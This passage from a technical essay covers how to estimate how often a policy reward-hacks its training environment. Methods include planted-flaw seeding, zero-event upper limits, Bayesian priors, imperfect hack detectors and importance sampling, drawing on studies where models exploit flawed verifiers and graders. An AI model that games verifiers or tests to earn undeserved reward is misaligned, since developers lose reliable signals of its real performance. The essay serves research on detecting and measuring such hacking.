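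*RTLReviewBench* (2026) measured such a difference by having twelve language models review hardware designs. Each of 42 designs appeared once with a *mutant*, an automatic change to a single operation, and once with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 mutants but 28 of 504 model-written bugs. Seeding with the mutants would have given an estimated total only 4% too low, because the reviewers found most of the bugs, but the estimate of missed bugs would have been about 9, less than a third of the true number.

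Ten of the twelve models missed more of the model-written bugs than of the mutants, possibly because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model-written bug sits in code that all looks right.

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes a similar problem in fuzzing. A program that injects bugs needs a way to reach them, so it tends to put them near code that is easy to reach. Natural bugs are often further away. Choosing locations at random would not solve this, because some injected bugs might then be impossible to trigger. A developer who plants flaws in a verifier has the same problem, because they must know how to exploit each one.

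The evidence is mixed on whether planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarizes an experiment with 17 programs that different people had written for the same task. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both seeded and natural errors ranged widely in difficulty, and the experimenters concluded that they were roughly equally hard to find. But errors of the same type differed in difficulty, so planting flaws of the same type as natural ones doesn't guarantee that they will be equally hard to find. Some seeded errors also corrected a natural one.

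In the experiment with 17 programs, software failures revealed the flaws, while the hardware reviewers were language models reading code. A flaw that is obvious to a reader may rarely cause a failure, and the reverse is also possible. A developer should therefore measure how hard planted flaws are to find using the same kind of auditor that will do the real audit.

A second auditor can help check whether the planted flaws were as hard to find as natural exploits. Suppose the auditor who found 15 of 20 planted flaws and 12 natural exploits had found only 5 of the 10 natural exploits that another auditor reported. The first auditor's sensitivity would then be 75% for planted flaws but about 50% for natural ones. The overlap gives an estimated total of 12 × 10/5 = 24 natural exploits, while seeding gives 16. Overlap estimates are usually too low, so the planted flaws were probably too easy to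 find, although with such small numbers the difference could be chance.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest recent test with both planted and natural flaws is a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source software for security flaws. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and 18 natural ones, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

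The counts of planted and real flaws both needed correcting. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported 70 planted flaws, which made the success rate 77%, but the organizers later reduced the number to 63. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the competition's records in *SoK* and counted 25 distinct real flaws instead of 18.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many real flaws the systems missed, which DARPA did not calculate. With 18 real finds, the seeding formula gives 18 × 63/54 = 21 real flaws in total, fewer than the 25 found in the later count. With 25 finds, it gives about 29, with a range of 27 to 34 based on the exact 95% interval for the systems' sensitivity (75% to 93%).

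These totals are probably far too low for 54 million lines of code, because many of the planted flaws were easier to find than real ones. Zhang and colleagues report that 30 of the 63 were in code changes that the organizers had told the systems to examine. The changes containing planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long, whereas a real flaw could be anywhere in the software. In a few projects, the organizers chose flaws that were easy to find to test how well the systems could repair them.

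Zhang and colleagues also measured difficulty by running an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 of the other 29, which implies that they found 32 of the fuzzer's 34. Their sensitivity was about 94% for flaws that a fuzzer can find and 76% for the rest. All the projects used OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, and many had used it before the competition, so real flaws that a fuzzer could easily find were probably already gone. Using 76% instead of the overall 86% doubles the estimated number of real flaws left, from 4 to 8.

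The fuzzer's sensitivity also depended on the programming language. It found 30 of 40 planted flaws in C code but only 4 of 23 in Java code. Its overall sensitivity of 54% would be misleading if the natural flaws had a different mix of languages. If two thirds of them were in Java code, as were 12 of the 18 real finds in DARPA's count, its sensitivity would be about 37%.

Some failures had little to do with how hard a flaw was to find. Two of the strongest systems stopped working partway through the competition. Other systems merged several planted flaws that differed only by line number, or discarded valid finds because a flaw did not appear every time. A developer would want to know about such failures because they reduce the number of exploits that reach the repair list. But an audit's measured sensitivity includes the effects of failures such as crashes, so an estimate based on it applies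 only to that audit.

At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and one real flaw (DARPA, 2024). Dividing the one real flaw by 37% gives an estimated total of 2.7 real flaws in five software projects. But with only one real flaw found, chance alone would allow a total as high as 15. Seeding can measure an audit's sensitivity well and still give a poor estimate of the total if the audit finds few real flaws.

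### Environments with built-in exploits

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants four kinds of exploits across 21 text games, and a program records each time a model uses one. Hack rates for the twelve models averaged 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The researchers told the models to win the games, not to look for flaws, so these rates don't measure audit sensitivity. A model that didn't use an exploit may have missed it, or may have found it and decided not to use it. In one published transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a planted flaw that an auditor would have reported, but decided against using it because that would break the rules.

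The environments offer a useful way to vary difficulty. In one game, the researchers hid the same exploit at six levels of difficulty, from a location stated in the instructions to an encrypted file among many decoys. The hack rate fell as the exploit became harder to find. Two of the five models tested used it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. If a developer planted flaws at only one level, an auditor that behaved like these two models could appear to have a sensitivity of 100% or 0%, depending on the level.

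*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also assumes that the original games have no exploits. Its designers say the method is poorly suited to complex environments with existing bugs, which are the environments that need an audit.

A second collection, djinn, comes closer to testing an auditor. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier, plus one verifier meant to be secure. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, found about 35% of those in the test set. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

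Qwen's 35% rate is a kind of audit sensitivity, and its much lower unprompted rate shows how badly a hack rate can understate that sensitivity. If a developer had used the unprompted rate as Qwen's sensitivity, the seeding formula would have multiplied the number of natural flaws Qwen found by more than 20 instead of by about 3. An auditor should therefore receive the same instructions during calibration as in the real audit.

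Even so, the 35% doesn't transfer directly to other environments. EleutherAI put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions, which probably made them easier to find. The 35% is also an average over exploit types that varied in difficulty. But the models had not seen these types in this training, so their situation was closer to that of an auditor facing an unfamiliar flaw.

The djinn verifiers also had flaws that nobody had planted. In earlier training runs, many apparent hacks were honest but incorrect solutions that the secure verifier rejected and the flawed one accepted because its tests were incomplete. EleutherAI says later versions of the dataset have fewer such cases. A developer who counts every undeserved reward as the discovery of a planted flaw would overestimate the auditor's sensitivity, so a find must match a particular planted flaw to count.

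Rajan lists several other environments in which hacking is known by construction. One of them, ImpossibleBench, changes the tests so that no honest solution can pass, which makes any pass a hack. This identifies hacks reliably, but nobody knows how many ways there are to pass, so ImpossibleBench can't be used to measure what share of them an auditor finds.

### A procedure for training environments

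The untested procedure below combines the statistical method with lessons from the work on software and on environments with built-in exploits.

The developer first saves a clean copy of the environment and makes a second copy for the planted flaws. Exploits found in earlier audits are a good guide to which types to plant. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge modelled most of their planted flaws on past flaws but wrote new versions, so that AI systems could not recognize them from training data. Planting only familiar types would not measure how well the auditor detects new types, so the developer may also want to ask someone outside the audit team to invent a few.

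Estimating sensitivity separately for each type of flaw requires planting enough flaws of each type. If an auditor finds all five planted flaws of one type, this shows only that the audit's sensitivity to that type is at least 55%, with 95% confidence. With four types and 20 planted flaws of each, finding all 20 of a type would raise its lower limit to 86%. If planting that many flaws is too expensive, the developer can group the types into a few broad classes.

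Each class should include flaws at several levels of difficulty. To measure difficulty, the developer can have a trial auditor, which takes no part in the real audit, try to find each candidate flaw about ten times. The developer can then choose some flaws that the trial auditor finds almost every time, some that it finds occasionally and some that it never finds. If the trial auditor resembles the real one, its success rates are a better guide to difficulty than the developer's opinion.

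Before the audit, the developer should run each planted flaw to confirm that it earns the reward, and check that the verifier still accepts honest solutions. Faulty simulations inflated the apparent miss rate in the hardware study. Most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator before the researchers audited the simulations that decided whether a design was correct. The developer should also rerun any known natural exploits on the seeded copy, in case a planted flaw has blocked one.

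Planted flaws can interfere with each other and with natural exploits. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one planted flaw kept halting the software and prevented the systems from reaching two others. In a training environment, an auditor that has found an easy planted flaw may stop looking for natural exploits in the same task. Planting at most one flaw per task and leaving most tasks untouched helps limit this interference. For example, 20 of 200 tasks, chosen at random, could each contain one planted flaw.

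The auditors should not know which flaws are planted, how many there are, or where they are. The developer should remove anything that would reveal the planted flaws, such as recent edit dates. After the audit, someone with the list of planted flaws checks each finding against it and calculates the sensitivity for each class of flaw.

The developer should never train a model on the seeded copy. Instead, the developer repairs the natural exploits in the clean copy, then tries every planted exploit there before training begins. If one earns the reward, either a planted flaw ended up in the clean copy or the environment already had the same flaw, and the developer needs to repair it either way.

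## What zero observed hacks does and does not show

A developer who has repaired every known exploit may test the environment again and see no hacks. The Good-Turing estimate is then zero, and two auditors' empty lists have no overlap to measure. But the number of attempts still gives an upper limit on how often hacks occur.

### The rule of three

If each episode independently has probability p of a hack, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one hack more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

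p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this *rule of three* to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

The table gives the exact limit for several numbers of clean episodes (those without an observed hack) and the average number of hacks in a million further episodes at that rate.

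| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the hack rate | Hacks in a million episodes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 630,000 |
| 49 | 5.9% | 59,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A training run reaches a million episodes in only 40 steps at the 25,000 attempts per step that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6. To be 95% confident that the expected number of hacks in a run is below one, a developer must observe no hacks in about three times as many episodes as the run will contain. This assumes a fixed policy, but training can raise the hack rate.

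One shortcut in Claude Mythos Preview's training occurred in 0.01% of episodes. A developer would need to examine about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a hack that rare at least once.

Seeing no hacks is not very different from seeing one. In 1,000 episodes, the upper limit on the hack rate is 0.30% if no hacks are seen and 0.47% if one is.

The limit is misleading if the auditor keeps testing until a batch comes out clean. Suppose an auditor runs 100 episodes, repairs whatever turns up and runs another 100. If the true rate is 3% and none of the repairs works, each batch still has about a 5% chance of being clean. Over 20 batches, the chance of at least one clean batch is about 62%. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the size of a final test in advance and reporting its result whatever happens.

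### How the answer depends on prior beliefs

Bayesian statistics can estimate the rate itself, rather than an upper limit, but it requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes how likely each rate seemed before the test. The analyst multiplies the prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of a clean log at each rate, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions in this way.

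Under the simplest prior, every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After n clean episodes, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.1% for 1,000 episodes. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* that ignorance has no unique definition, so this prior is only one way to express it. Another is to assume that the rate is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and so on down the scale. They consider this closer to how people usually reason about software.

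The table shows what four priors imply after the same 1,000 episodes with no observed hacks. Jeffreys' prior is a common default that gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

| Prior | Average rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Each factor of ten equally likely, down to one in a million | 0.016% | 0.08% |
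| Each factor of ten equally likely, down to one in a billion | 0.0075% | 0.04% |

The average rates differ by a factor of 13, although the data are identical. An analyst who reports a Bayesian estimate from a log with no observed hacks should therefore state the prior and show the result under at least one other prior.

The analyst may also allow for the possibility that the verifier has no exploits at all. Such a verifier cannot reward a hack, however long the run lasts or however much the policy changes. Suppose the analyst gives this possibility a 50% chance before the test and uses the third prior in the table for the case where exploits exist. After 1,000 clean episodes, the chance that there are no exploits rises to about 69%. From a starting value of 10%, it rises only to about 20%.

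These figures depend heavily on the lowest rate at which we assume the policy could use an exploit. Bertolino and Strigini compare two engineers who each see a million successful tests. The first starts with a 10% chance that the program is perfect, and assumes that an imperfect program has a failure rate of at least one in a million. The second starts with a 50% chance, but allows for failure rates as low as one in 10¹⁴. After the tests, the first engineer is about 87% confident that the program is perfect and the second only about 64%, even though the first started with less confidence. No test result can correct the assumption about the lowest possible failure rate, and there is no obvious minimum rate for exploits.

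*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when the limit goes into later calculations. For example, suppose environment A has had no hacks in 100 episodes, and environment B has had 100 hacks in 10,000 episodes. The upper limit is about 3% for A and 1.2% for B, so a developer who ranks them by this limit would repair A first. Yet B certainly has an exploit, and A may have none. If all hack rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the expected rate is about 1% for both.

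### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Safety-critical software often needs much lower failure rates than training environments do. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss an aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They argue that software should not be exempt from such requirements, but conclude that testing cannot show whether complex software meets them.

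Their main calculation starts from a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When the future period t is as long as the failure-free period already observed, t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. Engineers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. On the same assumptions, 1,000 clean episodes give a 0.1% chance that the next million will be clean, and 100,000 clean episodes give a 9% chance.

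Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also ask what engineers would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be enough. In their example, the system must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the engineers have tested it for 1,000 hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the chance is 46% before the test and 50% after it, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

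A developer could try to justify a strong prior from experience with similar environments. If an audit procedure has worked on all n environments so far, and all success rates seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it will work on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%. But this assumes that the next environment is like the others, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

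Finding and fixing flaws doesn't solve the problem either, because each improvement takes longer than the last. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Each repair also makes earlier clean episodes less relevant, because it may have added a new flaw. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by it. Suppose a developer sees 900 clean episodes, then a hack, repairs the verifier and sees 100 more clean episodes. The cautious approach is to count only the last 100, which gives a limit of 3% instead of about 0.3%.

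An alternative is to avoid relying on a very low rate. In Britain, nuclear industry guidelines at the time barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants therefore needed separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent in training is to look for hacks during the run and withdraw their rewards, as Xiaomi did. Special sampling methods can also measure some rates that are too low for ordinary testing.

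### Allowing for hacks that nobody detects

An episode can look clean because the detector missed a hack. If the detector recognizes a share s of hacks, then detected hacks occur at a rate of s × p, and the clean episodes limit only this product. The upper limit on the hack rate itself is therefore about

3 / (s × n).

With 1,000 clean episodes and a perfect detector, the upper limit on the hack rate is 0.3%. On terminal tasks, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when it could see the attacker's reasoning, which would raise the limit to 0.37%, and 44% when it could not, which would raise it to 0.68%. The small detector that caught 9% without the reasoning would give a limit of 3.3%.

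These detectors also flagged about 5% of legitimate work, so 1,000 honest episodes would produce about 50 flags. To report zero hacks, someone would have to review and clear every flag. If the reviewer sometimes clears a real hack, s must account for those mistakes too.

The value of s is uncertain. If the detector caught 15 of 20 known hacks, s could be as low as 51%, as in the example with planted flaws. Using 51% instead of 75% raises the limit for 1,000 clean episodes from 0.4% to about 0.6%. Confidence in this higher limit is at least 92.5% rather than 95%, because either calculation could be wrong by chance.

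Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that engineers using an imperfect detector may still be able to set a very low upper limit on the failure rate, but they cannot become arbitrarily confident in that limit without very strong assumptions about the detector. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the policy often hacks in a way the detector cannot detect. A million episodes with no detected hacks would not reduce this chance, because the log would look the same whether or not the policy was hacking in that way.

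### Allowing for repeated attempts

The rule of three works for repeated attempts if the auditor tests every task equally often. With 49 clean attempts at each of 200 tasks, the upper limit on the average hack rate is 3/9,800, or about 0.03%, even if some tasks are much easier to hack than others. The limit for any single task is still 5.9%. Averaging the single-task limits would also give 5.9% for the whole environment, which is nearly 200 times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits compounds their pessimism in this way.

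But if the auditor tests only a few tasks from a large environment, the number of tasks matters more than the number of episodes. In the worst case, the policy always hacks some tasks and never hacks the rest, so the auditor learns nothing new by repeating a task, and n in the exact formula should be the number of tasks. For 100 clean attempts at each of 10 randomly chosen tasks, the upper limit on the hack rate is then 26%, whereas the rule of three would give 0.3% if all 1,000 episodes were independent.

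Most cases lie between these extremes. A rough correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Suppose an auditor makes eight attempts at each of 125 tasks, and the correlation is 0.53, the figure Gupta and Joshi cite for verifier failures. The 1,000 episodes then count as about 212 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.4%.

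The same problem affects repeated use of known exploits. The 133 failed attacks on Zhong and colleagues' final KernelBench verifier used only 15 strategies. If the attacks were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 2.2%. If instead each strategy either always works or never does, there are 15 independent tests, and the upper limit on the share of such strategies that work is 18%.

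### Three attempts at each of 295 tasks

Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 could initially hack 295 tasks from three benchmarks without hints. After they hardened the verifiers, it attempted each task three more times, and on 201 tasks (68%) it never managed a hack.

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that any one task can't be hacked. If Opus 5 had a 20% chance of hacking the task on each attempt, it would fail all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). In training, a policy with the same success rate would earn many undeserved rewards from that task.

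Most of the 201 tasks still had an exploit, according to other results from the experiment. After hardening, Opus 5 hacked 96 of the three benchmarks' 310 tasks without hints and 254 when it could read the verifier, so at least 158 tasks had an exploit but were not hacked without hints. Only 13 of the tasks not hacked without hints were outside the 201, so at least 145 of the 201 must still have been hackable.

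In the clearest example, Opus 5 failed all 159 of its attempts to hack 53 KernelBench tasks without hints, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.9% on its average success rate across those tasks. But it hacked 47 of them when it could read the verifier.

These results are consistent because the limit applies to Opus 5's success rate without hints, not to the number of exploits. The 1.9% figure is more useful for a policy that behaves like Opus 5 without hints, but the 47 tasks matter more if the policy becomes better at finding exploits.

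### Forty-nine attempts at one task

Zhong and colleagues describe an exploit on another KernelBench task that attackers found twice when they could read the verifier, but never in 49 attempts without that access. The researchers say that finding the exploit did not strictly require reading the verifier, so a policy in training could still discover it.

The upper limit for 49 attempts is 5.9%. If attackers without access had a 1% chance of finding the exploit in each attempt, all 49 attempts would still fail about 61% of the time.

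The 5.9% limit covers only one exploit. Some of the 49 attempts could have used other exploits, so the limit does not apply to the task's total hack rate.

### One attempt at each of 61 science tasks

Rajan tested graders in Terminal-Bench-Science, where tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An AI agent had an hour to attack each task. It had to work out what the grader checks, build a substitute grader to practise on, and try at least three types of attack. It was not allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading.

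The agent earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks it finished, so the exact 95% upper limit on its average success rate is 4.8%. This result doesn't depend on a judge recognizing hacks, because no attempt was rewarded. But it covers only one attempt per task, by one agent that had to follow those rules. In a separate test, a model that could read the verifier hacked 1 of 67 science tasks, while the same model without that access hacked none.

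Rajan also tested the graders without an attacker. A program took correct outputs from the reference solutions, made them wrong in known ways and submitted them to the real graders. It produced 780 altered outputs for 40 tasks, for example by multiplying values by a constant, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off part of the output.

Five of the 40 graders (12.5%) accepted a clearly wrong output. The agent had finished four of the five tasks that used these graders and earned nothing on any of them. Its count of zero hacks was therefore correct as a record of its own attacks, but at least four faulty graders went undetected.

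A 12.5% share of faulty graders is consistent with a 4.8% limit on the agent's success rate, because the program started from correct answers, which an attacker would not normally have. Producing an almost correct answer may be as hard as doing the task, so some of these flaws may be of little use for cheating. They could still affect training if a policy makes a similar error in a genuine attempt at the task and receives full reward.

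The other 35 graders rejected every clearly wrong output, but the rule of three does not give an upper limit on their error rates in training. The program made about 20 altered outputs per task from fixed recipes, and a policy would make different mistakes with different frequencies.

Rajan repaired four of the five faulty graders, and the repaired versions rejected all the listed wrong outputs and still accepted the reference solution. An expert in the field needs to decide how large an underestimate the fifth grader should allow, because some legitimate methods underestimate the values in the result.

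## Estimating exploit rates too low to sample directly

If a policy hacks once in a million episodes, a developer must run a million episodes on average to see one hack. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer, because the developer samples episodes from a model that hacks more often than the policy, then corrects for the difference. In *tail extrapolation*, the developer measures how likely the policy is to fail on each of a few hundred inputs, then uses the highest probabilities to predict the maximum among many thousands of inputs.

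*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) stated the general problem of estimating the probability of an output that random sampling would almost never produce. Most later work concerns harmful answers to users, but EleutherAI has tried importance sampling on reward exploits.

### How importance sampling works

Let p(x) be the probability that the policy produces a particular attempt x, and let q(x) be the probability that the cheating model, called the *proposal*, produces it. The developer draws n attempts from the proposal and gives each one a weight,

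w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The estimated hack rate is the total weight of the hacks divided by the number of attempts:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a hack and 0 for anything else. An attempt that the proposal makes a thousand times as often as the policy counts for a thousandth as much, so the estimate is correct on average. This requires the proposal to have some chance of producing every hack that the policy could produce.

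A language model writes one token at a time, so p(x) is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. In a longer episode, the workspace also responds to the model's actions. Given the same actions, those responses are equally probable under both models, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio.

Suppose the policy uses exploit A in 0.006% of attempts at a task and exploit B in 0.004%, for a total hack rate of 0.01%. The proposal uses A in 30% of attempts and B in 10%. For simplicity, treat all attempts that use the same exploit as identical. The weights are then 0.00006/0.3 = 0.0002 for A and 0.00004/0.1 = 0.0004 for B. If 100 draws contain 30 hacks through A and 10 through B, the estimate is

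(30 × 0.0002 + 10 × 0.0004) / 100 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Its standard error is about 13% of the true rate. Sampling from the policy itself would take about 560,000 attempts to reach the same precision.

The *effective sample size* shows how much the estimate depends on a few large weights. For the hacks, it is (Σw)²/Σw² = 0.01²/0.0000028, or about 36, so the 40 hacks are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones. If one weight is much larger than the rest, the effective sample size falls towards 1.

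The effective sample size can be high even when the proposal rarely samples an important hack. Suppose there is also an exploit C, which the policy uses in 0.09% of attempts but the proposal in only 0.001%. The true hack rate is now 0.1%. About 999 of every 1,000 samples of 100 draws will not contain C, and their estimates will be around 0.01%, ten times too low, with an effective sample size still around 36. In the remaining sample, C appears with a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 90%, which brings the average over all the samples up to the true rate.

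The developer can draw a tenth of the attempts from the policy itself, which keeps every weight below 10. This prevents the estimate of 90%, but C would still appear in only about 1% of samples.

False alarms also distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. In the example without C, honest attempts make up nearly all of the policy's output but only 60% of the proposal's, so each has a weight of about 1.7. If a judge wrongly flags one honest attempt, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 1.7%.

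### Choosing the proposal

The ideal proposal would produce only hacks, in the same proportions as the policy does. Every weight would then equal the hack rate, so a single draw would give the rate exactly. But building this proposal requires already knowing all the policy's hacks and their relative frequencies.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, approximated it for harmful answers by *steering* a model, which means changing its internal activations so that it refuses less often. They brought the steered model closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They then used trial samples to choose the settings.

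Handing control back early matters because small differences between the two models' probabilities multiply over a long attempt. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is about 8% of the number of attempts. After 10,000 tokens, a length that training episodes for coding agents can easily reach, it is practically zero.

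Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five models. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The lowest estimates have little direct support, because 10,000 answers cannot verify rates far below 1 in 10,000 and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer.

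Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated rate from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. If hack rates are as sensitive to wording, an estimate for one task may be of little use for predicting the rate on a similar task with different instructions.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own policy. But the tests covered only single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

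### EleutherAI's test on reward exploits

EleutherAI used its library of exploitable coding problems to study GPT-OSS-20b, an open model. Other models had been slow to learn to hack through reinforcement learning, if they learned at all, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of 14 types of exploit. They saved copies of the model during this training and measured how often each copy used 10 other types.

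To make the proposal, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy, called the *donor*, on exploits of those other types. The training examples paired problems with cheating solutions and included no reasoning. When the researchers let the donor reason, it often wrote about exploiting the verifier. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the studied model, which wrote the rest. Only the opening came from the donor, so the weight was the opening's probability under the studied model divided by its probability under the donor.

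The aim was to find openings that led to exploits but that the studied model could plausibly have written. At the first checkpoint, a typical five-word opening from the donor was about 440,000 times as probable under the studied model as one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The donor's openings also led to exploits more often, in 4.1% of attempts compared with 0.5% for Sonnet's. Longer openings from the donor produced more exploits but were much less probable.

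The table compares the estimates from openings of at least five words with the rates measured by ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that checkpoint is based on only two exploits, but sampling error in that measurement could not explain a gap that large. The early estimates typically depended on between 1 and 10 successful exploits with very unequal weights, so their effective sample sizes were tiny. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose by 50%. The later estimates are closer, but by then ordinary sampling could easily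 measure the rate, and three of them exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

The proposal had missed the most likely hacks, as in the example with exploit C. The donor's openings led the model to cheat deliberately, but most early exploits seemed accidental. Ordinary sampling found 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, and 35 of them followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, compared with 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44.

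EleutherAI warns that so many different texts can lead to a hack that a proposal could easily miss the most probable ones and greatly underestimate the rate. Even an accurate estimate for one class of hacks might leave out a more common class. The researchers conclude that they cannot yet use the method to certify that a training run is unlikely to produce a model that hacks.

### Predicting whether hacking will take off

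The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. The slope ranked all 6 cases that exceeded 10% above all 10 that did not. When Claude wrote the openings, the ranking was close to chance.

This test was easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from a model that had never trained on exploits. The trend therefore mostly distinguished a model that was learning to cheat from one that was not. A developer would need to distinguish between runs on the same tasks, and the exploit whose rate rises sharply might not be among those the donor learned.

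Studies of reinforcement learning suggest that a low starting rate is not enough for such a forecast. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems with two known loopholes. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach a hack rate of 50%. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing.

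Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator of how rewarded behaviour spreads from problem to problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the results of eight different training set-ups for a larger model. Its error in the median time to widespread hacking was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a forecast based on five real runs of each set-up.

The simulator still needs a starting hack rate for each problem. When the initial sample contains no hacks, the simulator uses a small positive number. Importance sampling could in principle provide a better number, but an estimate that is 100,000 times too low could make the forecast worse.

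Direct tests of the model may also give early warning of hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scored models during training by probing them on examples of hacks. Models that hacked in under 5% of attempts but had high probe scores went on to hack in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. Those that hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had low scores reached only 25%.

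### Estimating a rate without finding an example

Importance sampling estimates a rate of zero if no sample from the proposal contains a hack. Wu and Hilton compared it with methods that do not need an example of the rare behavior. They used small models with one to four layers and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

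One alternative splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines them across different inputs. With n inputs, this gives n² combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but Wu and Hilton give an example where it would fail. Finding an input that produces a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function is practically impossible, yet treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

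*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. The paper adapts *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. The method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, generates variations of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

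The method was usually more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to start training might reasonably prefer overestimates.

Neither method transfers easily to exploits. The researchers could check from the final activations alone whether the model would produce the token, but a hack depends on a whole episode and on how the verifier responds to it.

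### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how high the risk will be on the worst of many future inputs. They first estimate the probability p that each test input produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score,

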